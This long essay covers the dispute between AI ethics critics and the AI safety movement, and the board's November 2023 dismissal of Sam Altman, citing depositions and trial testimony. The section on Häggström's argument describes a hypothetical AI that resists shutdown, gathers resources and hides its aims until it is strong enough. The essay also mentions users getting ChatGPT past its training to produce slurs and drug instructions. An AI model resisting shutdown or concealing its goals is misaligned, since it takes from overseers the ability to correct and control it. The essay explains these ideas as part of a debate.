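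They objected mainly to the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes of text, including a filtered version of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The researchers argued that even this much text doesn't represent everybody, because young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet than others, and the methods for collecting and filtering pages narrow the sample further. For example, OpenAI chose the web pages for GPT-2 by following links that Reddit users had posted, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. The researchers concluded that racist and misogynistic views were more common in the data than in the population, and that models would spread them further.

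The size of the data also led to what they called documentation debt, which Bender defines in lecture slides as having datasets that are undocumented and too big to document afterwards. If a chatbot told an employer that a job applicant had a criminal record, for example, and there were no records of its training data, the applicant might never find out where the claim came from or whom to complain to. The researchers recommended setting aside money for documentation at the start and collecting no more data than the project can document.

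Bender and colleagues also objected to the environmental harm. They cited an estimate that one experiment, an automated search for the best model design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. Google researchers later put the true figure at a small fraction of the 284 tonnes. The lower figure does not settle whether the harm is shared fairly. Bender and colleagues asked why people in the Maldives, which may be mostly under water by 2100, should suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones in Dhivehi, their language.

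The researchers' claim that language models handle the form of language but not its meaning looks weaker now that the models can do so much more. Their criticism of the data doesn't depend on that claim, and neither does their warning that people easily mistake fluent text for the words of someone who knows the subject.

Less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew attention to the workers who had helped make its output less toxic. They read and labeled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter against such text. The lowest-paid earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). Sama, the San Francisco firm that employed them, calls itself an "ethical AI" company and says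 it has helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped build the tool, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023).

This complaint is connected to the one about training data. OpenAI needed the filter partly because it had trained its models on more web text than anyone could check. Bender and colleagues had wanted developers to pay for careful data selection at the start. OpenAI instead dealt with much of the problem later, leaving some of the burdensome work to people earning less than two dollars an hour. OpenAI could fairly reply that a chatbot without a filter would have been worse for its users, but that does not explain the low pay.

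Artists and writers complained that OpenAI had used their work without asking, crediting or paying them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, called this "massive data theft". Courts had barely begun to consider whether it was legally theft. The four researchers wanted a law requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, which would at least have let artists find out whether a company had used their pictures.

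When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training data, citing competition and safety. Many people in the safety community had wanted OpenAI to keep more of its research private, but critics of present harms thought this secrecy made the company harder to hold to account. The two groups' demands are partly compatible, because an outside auditor could inspect training data without publishing instructions for building the model.

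The critics' broadest objection was to the concentration of power. Only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, so their executives decided what those models were for. In 2015, Scott Alexander had treated corporate power as a minor worry compared with extinction. Gebru and her co-authors argued that it was already doing harm by increasing inequality.

### Gebru, Torres and the roots of the safety movement

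In November 2022, soon after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, Gebru published an essay in Wired arguing that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. In 2023, she told Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, how she had come to dislike the movement. Truthdig published their conversation as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

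Gebru said that when she first heard of effective altruism, over a decade earlier, its approach to giving had seemed too abstract and too far from any actual community. Someone then told her that even a minute chance of a superintelligence wiping out humanity outweighed everything else, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, but it hardly affected her work because the people who believed it were on the fringe of AI research. By 2023 they were funding much of that research. She mentioned Anthropic, which had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, and said she felt that these people were preventing her from doing her job.

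Gebru and Torres were writing a paper about the ideas behind this money. The same people kept appearing in different movements, and listing every connection made the paper unmanageable, so they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, perhaps by letting them live indefinitely. Extropians were the first organized transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect AI to begin improving itself and far surpass human intelligence. Cosmists want to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, try to reason better. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism.

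Torres gave Nick Bostrom as an example. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The term soon spread beyond academic circles. That June, Torres (2023) explained it to general readers in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. By then, the investor Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

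*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the drive to build AGI grew largely out of twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and America. Early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Some of them went on to develop transhumanism, which aimed to transcend humanity, and transhumanists were among the first to set out to build AGI. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survived along with the ideas. Their evidence includes the movement's preoccupation with IQ and some of its leading figures' approval of Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence they consider racist.

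Torres groups people who fear AI with people who want it as fast as possible, because both often hope for much the same future, in which people or their digital descendants live forever and spread through space. According to Torres, the two groups disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose (summarized in Jaiswal 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). That part of their thesis matters most for judging OpenAI, and it doesn't depend on this history. A hospital can test a program that reads chest X-rays on images with known diagnoses, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a program that is supposed to do anything, so its makers can't say which uses are safe. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for particular tasks instead. Many safety researchers also worry about how hard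 general systems are to test, though most of them would not want to give up on such systems for good.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't special and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose disagreements would make little sense to a medieval peasant until someone explained liberal democracy.

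But Brennan thinks Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI but reject transhumanism. The people who worry most about AI also think a catastrophe is fairly likely and could come within decades, so their worry doesn't rest on a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement is about facts rather than philosophy. Torres has since said that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists.

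James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to the thesis from the left. They thought it resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored the progressive side of each of these philosophies. They discuss their objections in *Are we living in fast times* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast.

Gebru and Torres have good evidence that the movements overlap, which is useful to know when reading Bostrom or Andreessen. They have much weaker evidence that this history explains why someone works on AI safety today, and the history cannot show that the danger is unreal. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced statistical correlation, which researchers now use to detect bias. Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it. A person can want AI systems to be safe and still reject the belief that humanity's destiny is to build AGI.

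### The pause letter of March 2023

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose the pause. They also asked for measures such as watermarks to help people recognize AI-generated images and text.

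The signers supported their case with OpenAI's own statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. "We agree. That point is now," the signers wrote, in the text that Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces. They also wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to risk losing control of civilization.

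Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected AI researchers, and Elon Musk both signed the letter, which had more than 2,000 signatures within days and eventually over 30,000. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, so the institute began to verify new signers. The Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk had left OpenAI on bad terms in 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023, so he had reasons unrelated to safety to want OpenAI to slow down.

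The institute had cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support of the letter, and the researchers who wrote it objected publicly. Mitchell said it wasn't clear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

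In their joint statement on March 31, Gebru and colleagues supported watermarking but called most of the letter fearmongering and hype. They said talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They agreed that technology executives should not make such decisions alone, but did not want academics funded by Silicon Valley to make them either. They wanted a say for the people AI was already affecting, such as immigrants under automated surveillance at borders, artists, and workers traumatized by filtering chatbot output. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the companies build.

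Their claim that the letter addressed no existing harms was too strong. The signers had asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and whether people should automate away all jobs, including fulfilling ones. But the letter did not mention underpaid labelers or artists whose work companies had taken.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said that citing a paper to support one sentence did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. This was a fair defense of the citation, but it did not explain why the institute had asked for a pause rather than for rules about existing systems.

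A government could have adopted both sets of proposals without weakening either, because they would have done different things. The six-month pause, which no leading laboratory carried out, would have left GPT-4 on sale and its training data secret. A law requiring OpenAI to disclose that data would not have stopped it from training a more powerful model.

### The extinction statement and what the companies stood to gain

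Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Altman had not signed the pause letter, but he and other OpenAI leaders signed this statement.

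Someone who had signed the pause letter welcomed the new approach in *Statement on AI extinction*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. A short claim was easier for a wide range of people to support, and a list of prominent names was easier to check. The signers included the philosopher David Chalmers and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. But the statement was also easy for AI companies to support because it committed them to nothing, so Altman could sign it and keep training models.

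Present-harm critics said that such warnings helped the companies. Bristow and colleagues collect several versions of this charge. A company that calls its technology dangerous is also telling investors, customers and possible recruits how powerful it is. Frightened politicians may turn to its executives for advice. Rules that are expensive to follow may hurt small competitors more than large companies. And if the rules cover only future systems that might cause extinction, companies can appear to welcome regulation while avoiding questions about copyright, pay and surveillance.

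OpenAI's behavior gave some support to that last version of the criticism. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the European Union's planned AI law. Critics had good reason to notice which rules OpenAI welcomed and which it opposed, although an executive can sincerely fear future systems and still oppose rules for present ones.

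The charge does not show that the warnings are false. People in the safety community were making them long before there was an AI industry to benefit, and many of the academics who signed had no product to sell. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. Bristow and colleagues conclude more cautiously that well-meaning academics may help the companies unintentionally. Some present-harm critics want safety advocates to admit this whether or not the risk is real, which seems reasonable.

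### The distraction argument

After the two open letters, many critics said that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from people AI was already harming. The journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Writers often state this complaint in a sentence, but the full argument needs several premises:

1. The attention, money and political effort available for dealing with AI's harms are more or less fixed.
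2. Warnings about extinction take up a large share of them.
3. Without the warnings, much of that share would go to harms AI already causes, and would reduce them.
4. The risk of extinction is so small, or the warnings do so little to reduce it, that they are not worth this cost.
5. People should not draw help away from those who are suffering now for so little in return.

Therefore, people who care about the harms of AI should stop giving such warnings, or give far fewer.

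The first three premises are empirical. The fourth is mostly empirical, but weighing a small chance of extinction against certain harm to fewer people also requires a moral judgment. The fifth is a moral claim that almost everyone in the safety community would accept. The argument therefore consists mainly of predictions about what happens to concern for present harms when extinction gets more attention.

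In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has taught AI ethics but considers himself closer to the safety side, explains why the first premise could fail. If a newspaper always prints ten articles about AI a month, each article about extinction replaces one about something else. But if alarm about extinction persuades the editor to print twenty, there may be more articles about bias as well. Which of these happens is a question for research, and Häggström thought the critics' certainty was premature because two preliminary, inconclusive studies had pointed the other way.

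The premise that attention to future harms takes attention away from present ones is probably true in some places and false in others. A parliamentary hearing has room for only a few witnesses, so inviting someone to talk about extinction may mean leaving out someone who labeled data in Nairobi. Public interest in AI can grow much more easily, so newspaper coverage of extinction may not reduce coverage of present harms.

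Häggström thinks the fourth premise matters even more. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story", and if she is right then money spent on it is mostly wasted. Häggström gives a three-step case that the risk is real:

- Machines could greatly exceed humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking control. Evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, and it would be strange if it had found the best possible design.
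- Such machines may come fairly soon, especially if AI learns to do AI research.
- Unless people take great care, the goals of these machines may conflict with human welfare.

He supports the last step with two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine could have making paper clips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any goal. A machine with the goal of making paper clips has reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since it can't make paper clips while it is off. It may also have reason to hide its aims until it is strong enough to act on them.

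Häggström acknowledges that his argument is not a proof. Someone could reject his first two steps by doubting that current methods will lead to such machines, as many critics of present harms did. That doubt was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. The last step depends on how training shapes an AI's goals, which arguments about all possible minds can't settle.

The argument that warnings about future AI risk distract from present harms can fail even if the risk is imaginary, because the warnings might attract new attention without taking any away from present harms. If the risk is real, some warnings might still not be worth making, because they frighten people without making anyone safer.

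### What each side thinks the other gets wrong

In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström found the hostility less mutual than this suggests. When he looked for people telling the other side to be quiet, he found them overwhelmingly among present-harm critics. The safety researchers he had talked to hardly ever complained about the critics' work, and were mostly annoyed at being told that their own was pernicious.

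He based his finding on the literature and conversations with people he knew, not on a survey. The safety community also had less reason to complain, because by 2023 it had wealthy donors and the attention of governments. Bristow and colleagues report that people on the safety side had dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues" or attempts to gain status. They also note that companies had penalized some researchers for speaking about present harms, then invested in the safety community's concerns or at least claimed to share them.

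Present-harm critics think safety advocates make up probabilities for disasters they can't describe in detail. They see safety advocates as a narrow group, mostly white men from elite universities, who claim to speak for humanity. They suspect these people worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI harms likely to reach them. They also think safety advocates have been too willing to work with the companies causing the damage. They have some grounds for this last criticism, since the safety community funded OpenAI and sent it staff.

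Safety advocates think the critics have never given a good reason for being so confident that catastrophe won't happen. They argue that calling a language model "spicy autocorrect" doesn't show what later models will be unable to do. They compare working only on bias, when AI might kill everyone, to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Many also consider the TESCREAL thesis a smear. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres quoted Hinton's remark that superhuman AI is a more serious threat than discrimination, but cut its ending, where Hinton added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

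Häggström also speculates about why present-harm critics dismiss the risk. He suggests that some have called it science fiction so often that they have come to believe it, and that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups have trouble with a danger that threatens everybody equally. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. It is also the least useful, because critics can explain away his own beliefs just as easily. He gives better advice to his own side, which is to talk less about people who might live in thousands of years and more about the danger to people alive today.

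Another complaint from the safety side is that ethics proposals are hard to turn into engineering. An engineer can measure how often a model helps someone make a weapon and then train it to refuse, but it is much less clear what code to write in response to the claim that a system reinforces social inequality. Even "bias" has many mathematical definitions, and an engineer has to choose one. Bristow and colleagues describe an odd reversal in which present-harm critics expect developers to fix problems the critics see as social, which are usually harder to fix, while the safety community often doubts that developers can solve problems it sees as technical.

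The complaint is fair for some demands but not for others. "Document the training data", "report the energy used" and "pay the labelers more" are clear instructions that a company could follow without new research. Some other demands were never meant for engineers, because they call for laws or for a decision not to build something. Safety advocates are also not in a strong position to complain, since Häggström himself writes that nobody has yet produced a convincing plan for aligning a superintelligent AI.

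For a while after ChatGPT's release, both sides faced the same engineering problem. Users soon found ways to make the chatbot produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, although OpenAI had trained it not to. Scott Alexander wrote in December 2022 that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared murderous AI "need to get on the same side right away", because the leading companies did not know how to control their systems. Häggström agrees and thinks both groups' natural opponents are the accelerationists.

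Other alliances were possible. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI posed an existential risk, LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell of "Stochastic Parrots") argued that it did not, against Bengio and Tegmark. Torres does not trust safety advocates as allies, expecting them to join the accelerationists as soon as they believe they have solved alignment. Häggström finds some support for this in the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all signed the extinction statement but kept racing to develop AI. But most people who feared AI did not run an AI company, and they could support a law on training data without agreeing with Torres about what to do with a superintelligence.

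## The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In 2023, two people with ties to effective altruism sat on the small board that controlled OpenAI. The board fired Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, and he had his job back five days later. Most of the sworn testimony made public since then supports the explanation that four directors no longer believed what Altman told them, although many people saw the firing as a fight over the dangers of AI or an attempt by effective altruists to take over the company.

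### The board and its powers

OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors at the time of the dismissal. Three worked for the company: Altman; its president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University.

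Toner and McCauley were the two directors with ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left it. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organizations. Sutskever worried about superhuman AI but was not part of the movement, and D'Angelo had no formal role in it.

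OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting, as long as they agreed in writing. The board also chose the chief executive. Investors had no vote, so even Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI $10 billion in cash and computing credits, could not block a dismissal. This arrangement was meant to let the directors put the mission ahead of profit when the two conflicted.

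The four votes that removed Altman in November would not have been enough at the start of 2023, before three other directors left the board: the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, a technology executive who has children with Elon Musk. Altman had told Zilis in February that she had to leave because Musk was setting up a rival company. In a deposition (sworn testimony given before a trial) on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam".

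### November 17 to 22

Around noon on Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were firing him. Half an hour later they announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them and that they had lost confidence in him, but they gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the board had also removed as its chair, resigned within hours, and so did three senior researchers. Microsoft had almost no warning. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the firing was not a hostile takeover.

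By Saturday several investors were trying to get Altman reinstated. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees cash out some of their stock. The company said in an internal memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance". The directors agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back, but a deadline passed without a deal. Meanwhile Altman was at his house in San Francisco, planning his return with help from Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, and the communications consultant Chris Lehane.

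On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati and other executives wanted a new board, and Murati intended to rehire both men. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. In response, dozens of employees said they would quit.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and several colleagues would run a new AI research team there. OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to follow them "unless all current board members resign". Of about 770 employees, 745 eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who also publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal.

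The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday, November 22. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

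Microsoft's offer had made the board's legal power nearly useless, because the directors could decide who ran OpenAI but could not stop its staff from leaving. If almost everyone moved to Microsoft, they would build much the same models for a company that no nonprofit controlled. During a meeting that week, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner said something to the effect that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

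Toner's remark appalled many employees, but it follows from OpenAI's rules, under which the company's first duty was to humanity, not to its investors or staff. Anyone who accepted the race argument could also think the world would be safer without OpenAI, though that argument is much weaker if the staff continue their work elsewhere. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

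The letter is good evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, but weak evidence that they thought he was honest, because many stood to lose money if the share sale failed and others feared for the company's safety work. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later told a jury that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about AI safety, according to a trial report on the website SarkariForms. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). In his deposition, he had said that he never expected employees to feel strongly either way.

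### A dispute over safety

Many people first guessed that the board had dismissed Altman because the directors thought OpenAI was moving too fast. ChatGPT's success had widened a split between staff who wanted to sell products quickly and staff who wanted more caution, and Altman had announced several new products at a conference less than two weeks before his dismissal. Sutskever helped lead the company's research on controlling superhuman AI. On November 22, the press reported that staff had warned the board about a secret project called Q*, which was meant to improve AI's reasoning and could reportedly do grade-school mathematics. Toner and Sutskever later gave other reasons for the dismissal.

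Within days of the firing, Shear denied that a specific disagreement about safety had caused it. He had spoken publicly about his own fears of AI, so he had no obvious reason to hide such a motive, but he was new to the company and relied on what the directors told him. The law firm WilmerHale finished its investigation for the new board in March 2024. OpenAI's summary of the findings attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

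The public could not check how WilmerHale had reached these conclusions, because OpenAI released no written report. The New Yorker found in April 2026 that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman told the magazine that new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Zilis, who had left the board by the time of the firing, testified that she was most worried by her impression that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Still, the agreement between Shear and WilmerHale is some evidence for their shared view, because the old board had chosen Shear and the new one had hired WilmerHale.

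Safety was still relevant, because it was one of the subjects on which directors and executives said Altman had misled them. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. The most specific example involves the company's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. In a 2023 memo for the independent directors, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, one of the company's top lawyers, thought of sending the model GPT-4 Turbo to that group.

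When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about this in 2025, he said he had never spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. He said he had believed the story because Murati told him.

Murati confirmed the main part of it in a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she testified Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said "no". Her testimony is stronger evidence than the memo because she was under oath and describing her own conversation. But she was also the source for Sutskever's version, so her testimony does not add a second witness.

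Shear's denial is compatible with what Toner and Murati said. Even if there was no dispute over a particular product or policy, the directors may have felt that they could not oversee safety if they had to rely on Altman for information. A director could be content with how fast OpenAI was moving and still want to know which models had been through a safety review.

### The theory of an effective altruist plot

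The theory that effective altruists planned the dismissal rests partly on Toner and McCauley's connections to the movement and on a paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic on safety. The strongest evidence for it came from Sutskever's deposition, in which he testified that the directors discussed a merger on the weekend after the firing, probably on Saturday, that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He and other directors spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever remembered Toner as the director most supportive of the merger, but did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

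Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the relationships with Sutskever one at a time: Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy had been associated with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. An outsider could reasonably be alarmed that directors with these ties had considered handing OpenAI to a competitor that effective altruists had helped to fund.

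But the rest of the deposition makes a plot unlikely. Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes they needed. Sutskever did not share their ties, and Toner testified that the process began when he contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, according to The Verge's live blog of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Sutskever said he had not been in frequent contact with her or McCauley before that. He thought Toner's paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and he had at one point supported removing her from the board. He was also "very unhappy" about the merger idea.

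D'Angelo fits the theory no better. Sutskever thought the person who had asked him to compile his evidence was most likely D'Angelo, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four that Altman's side accepted on the new board. The merger talks came after the dismissal and were, in Sutskever's words, "extremely brief". They look more like an attempt to find someone to run a company whose staff were about to leave than the board's purpose in firing Altman.

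Toner's views on AI risk may well have affected how seriously she took the complaints about Altman, and the same could be true of McCauley. It would be normal for directors to bring such priorities to a board whose stated job was to protect humanity, and doing so is far from planning to seize the company for the movement.

### A loss of trust

The remaining explanation is the one the board gave on the first day, that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Toner gave details on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the directors in advance about the release of ChatGPT, or that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies. She also said that two executives had complained to the board of "psychological abuse" and supplied screenshots, and that after her paper came out, Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Fortune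 (2024) quotes her saying that, after years of innocuous-sounding excuses, "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

Altman may not have thought ChatGPT worth announcing to the board, because it ran on a model much like ones that OpenAI was already selling access to, and few people there expected it to be so popular. The complaint about the startup fund is more serious, because Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI has said that the fund was temporarily in his name and that he had no financial interest in it. Even if that is true, he should have told the directors responsible for policing conflicts of interest.

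Taylor replied for the company that he was disappointed to see Toner return to the subject. He cited WilmerHale's findings and the share of employees who had asked for Altman back. Neither point directly addressed what she had said, since WilmerHale had also found a loss of trust, and most of the staff who signed the letter had not seen the directors' evidence.

#### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever's deposition in October 2025 made that evidence clearer. He had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and setting them against each other. Asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He said he had not sent it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the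 discussions about Altman's removal.

Most of the memo's examples that came up in the deposition were about management, not AI. One was that Altman had told Sutskever and another research leader, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Another dated from the years before Anthropic, when Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither agreeing nor refusing, because he thought the demands were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright.

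In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), it drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, that the reporters described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The magazine put Sutskever's material at about 70 pages. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that these pages dealt with both Altman and Brockman, and Sutskever testified that he had written a separate memo about Brockman. The 52-page memo in the court case is therefore most likely the larger part of the 70 pages, though this is an inference from the descriptions, and the two page counts may include different attachments.

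The memo's weakness is that so much of it came from one person. Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. She was also his source for the claim that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran before OpenAI, for similar behavior. She was repeating what another executive had told her, and Sutskever did not check with that executive. He also did not speak to several other people whom the memo named as witnesses, because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He suggested that the directors talk to some of them but did not know whether anyone had.

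He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He also said he had learned no facts that changed his view. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both would have given him a reason to go easy on Altman, which makes his testimony more credible than if he had stood to gain from embarrassing the company. However, he had founded a rival AI company in 2024.

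#### What the witnesses and Altman said at trial

Several of the people involved testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner described a pattern of behavior, rather than a single cause, that involved "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley described "repeated crisis events stemming from Sam's behavior", as Futurism reported.

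Toner also testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis supported this part of her account and said the whole board was extremely concerned that it had not been told beforehand. Zilis was close to Musk, and his lawyers represented her, but she was not simply hostile to Altman, as she sent him a kind message on the day of the firing. She was also troubled by a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She said this was because Helion had no finished product, so the deal would have been a large bet on a speculative technology.

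Murati is the most useful witness because her evidence counted against both Altman and the board. She said that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other, and that after he returned he kept putting off hard decisions and telling people what they wanted to hear. But she had wanted him back, and Robertson and colleagues report her saying that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Like Sutskever, she now runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI.

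Altman denied being dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, began by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and he replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he attributed the trouble with the directors to "misunderstandings", criticized how they handled his removal, and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

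Misunderstandings could explain some of the complaints. An executive who dislikes conflict may tell two colleagues what each wants to hear without planning to deceive either, and Murati's description of Altman is close to that. If Murati remembers the conversation correctly, Altman also falsely said that lawyers had approved skipping a safety review, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The evidence that the four directors had lost trust in Altman is strong, because it comes from several people and begins before the firing. It is less certain that he deserved their distrust in every case, because so many of the examples come from Murati and the directors apparently did little to check them.

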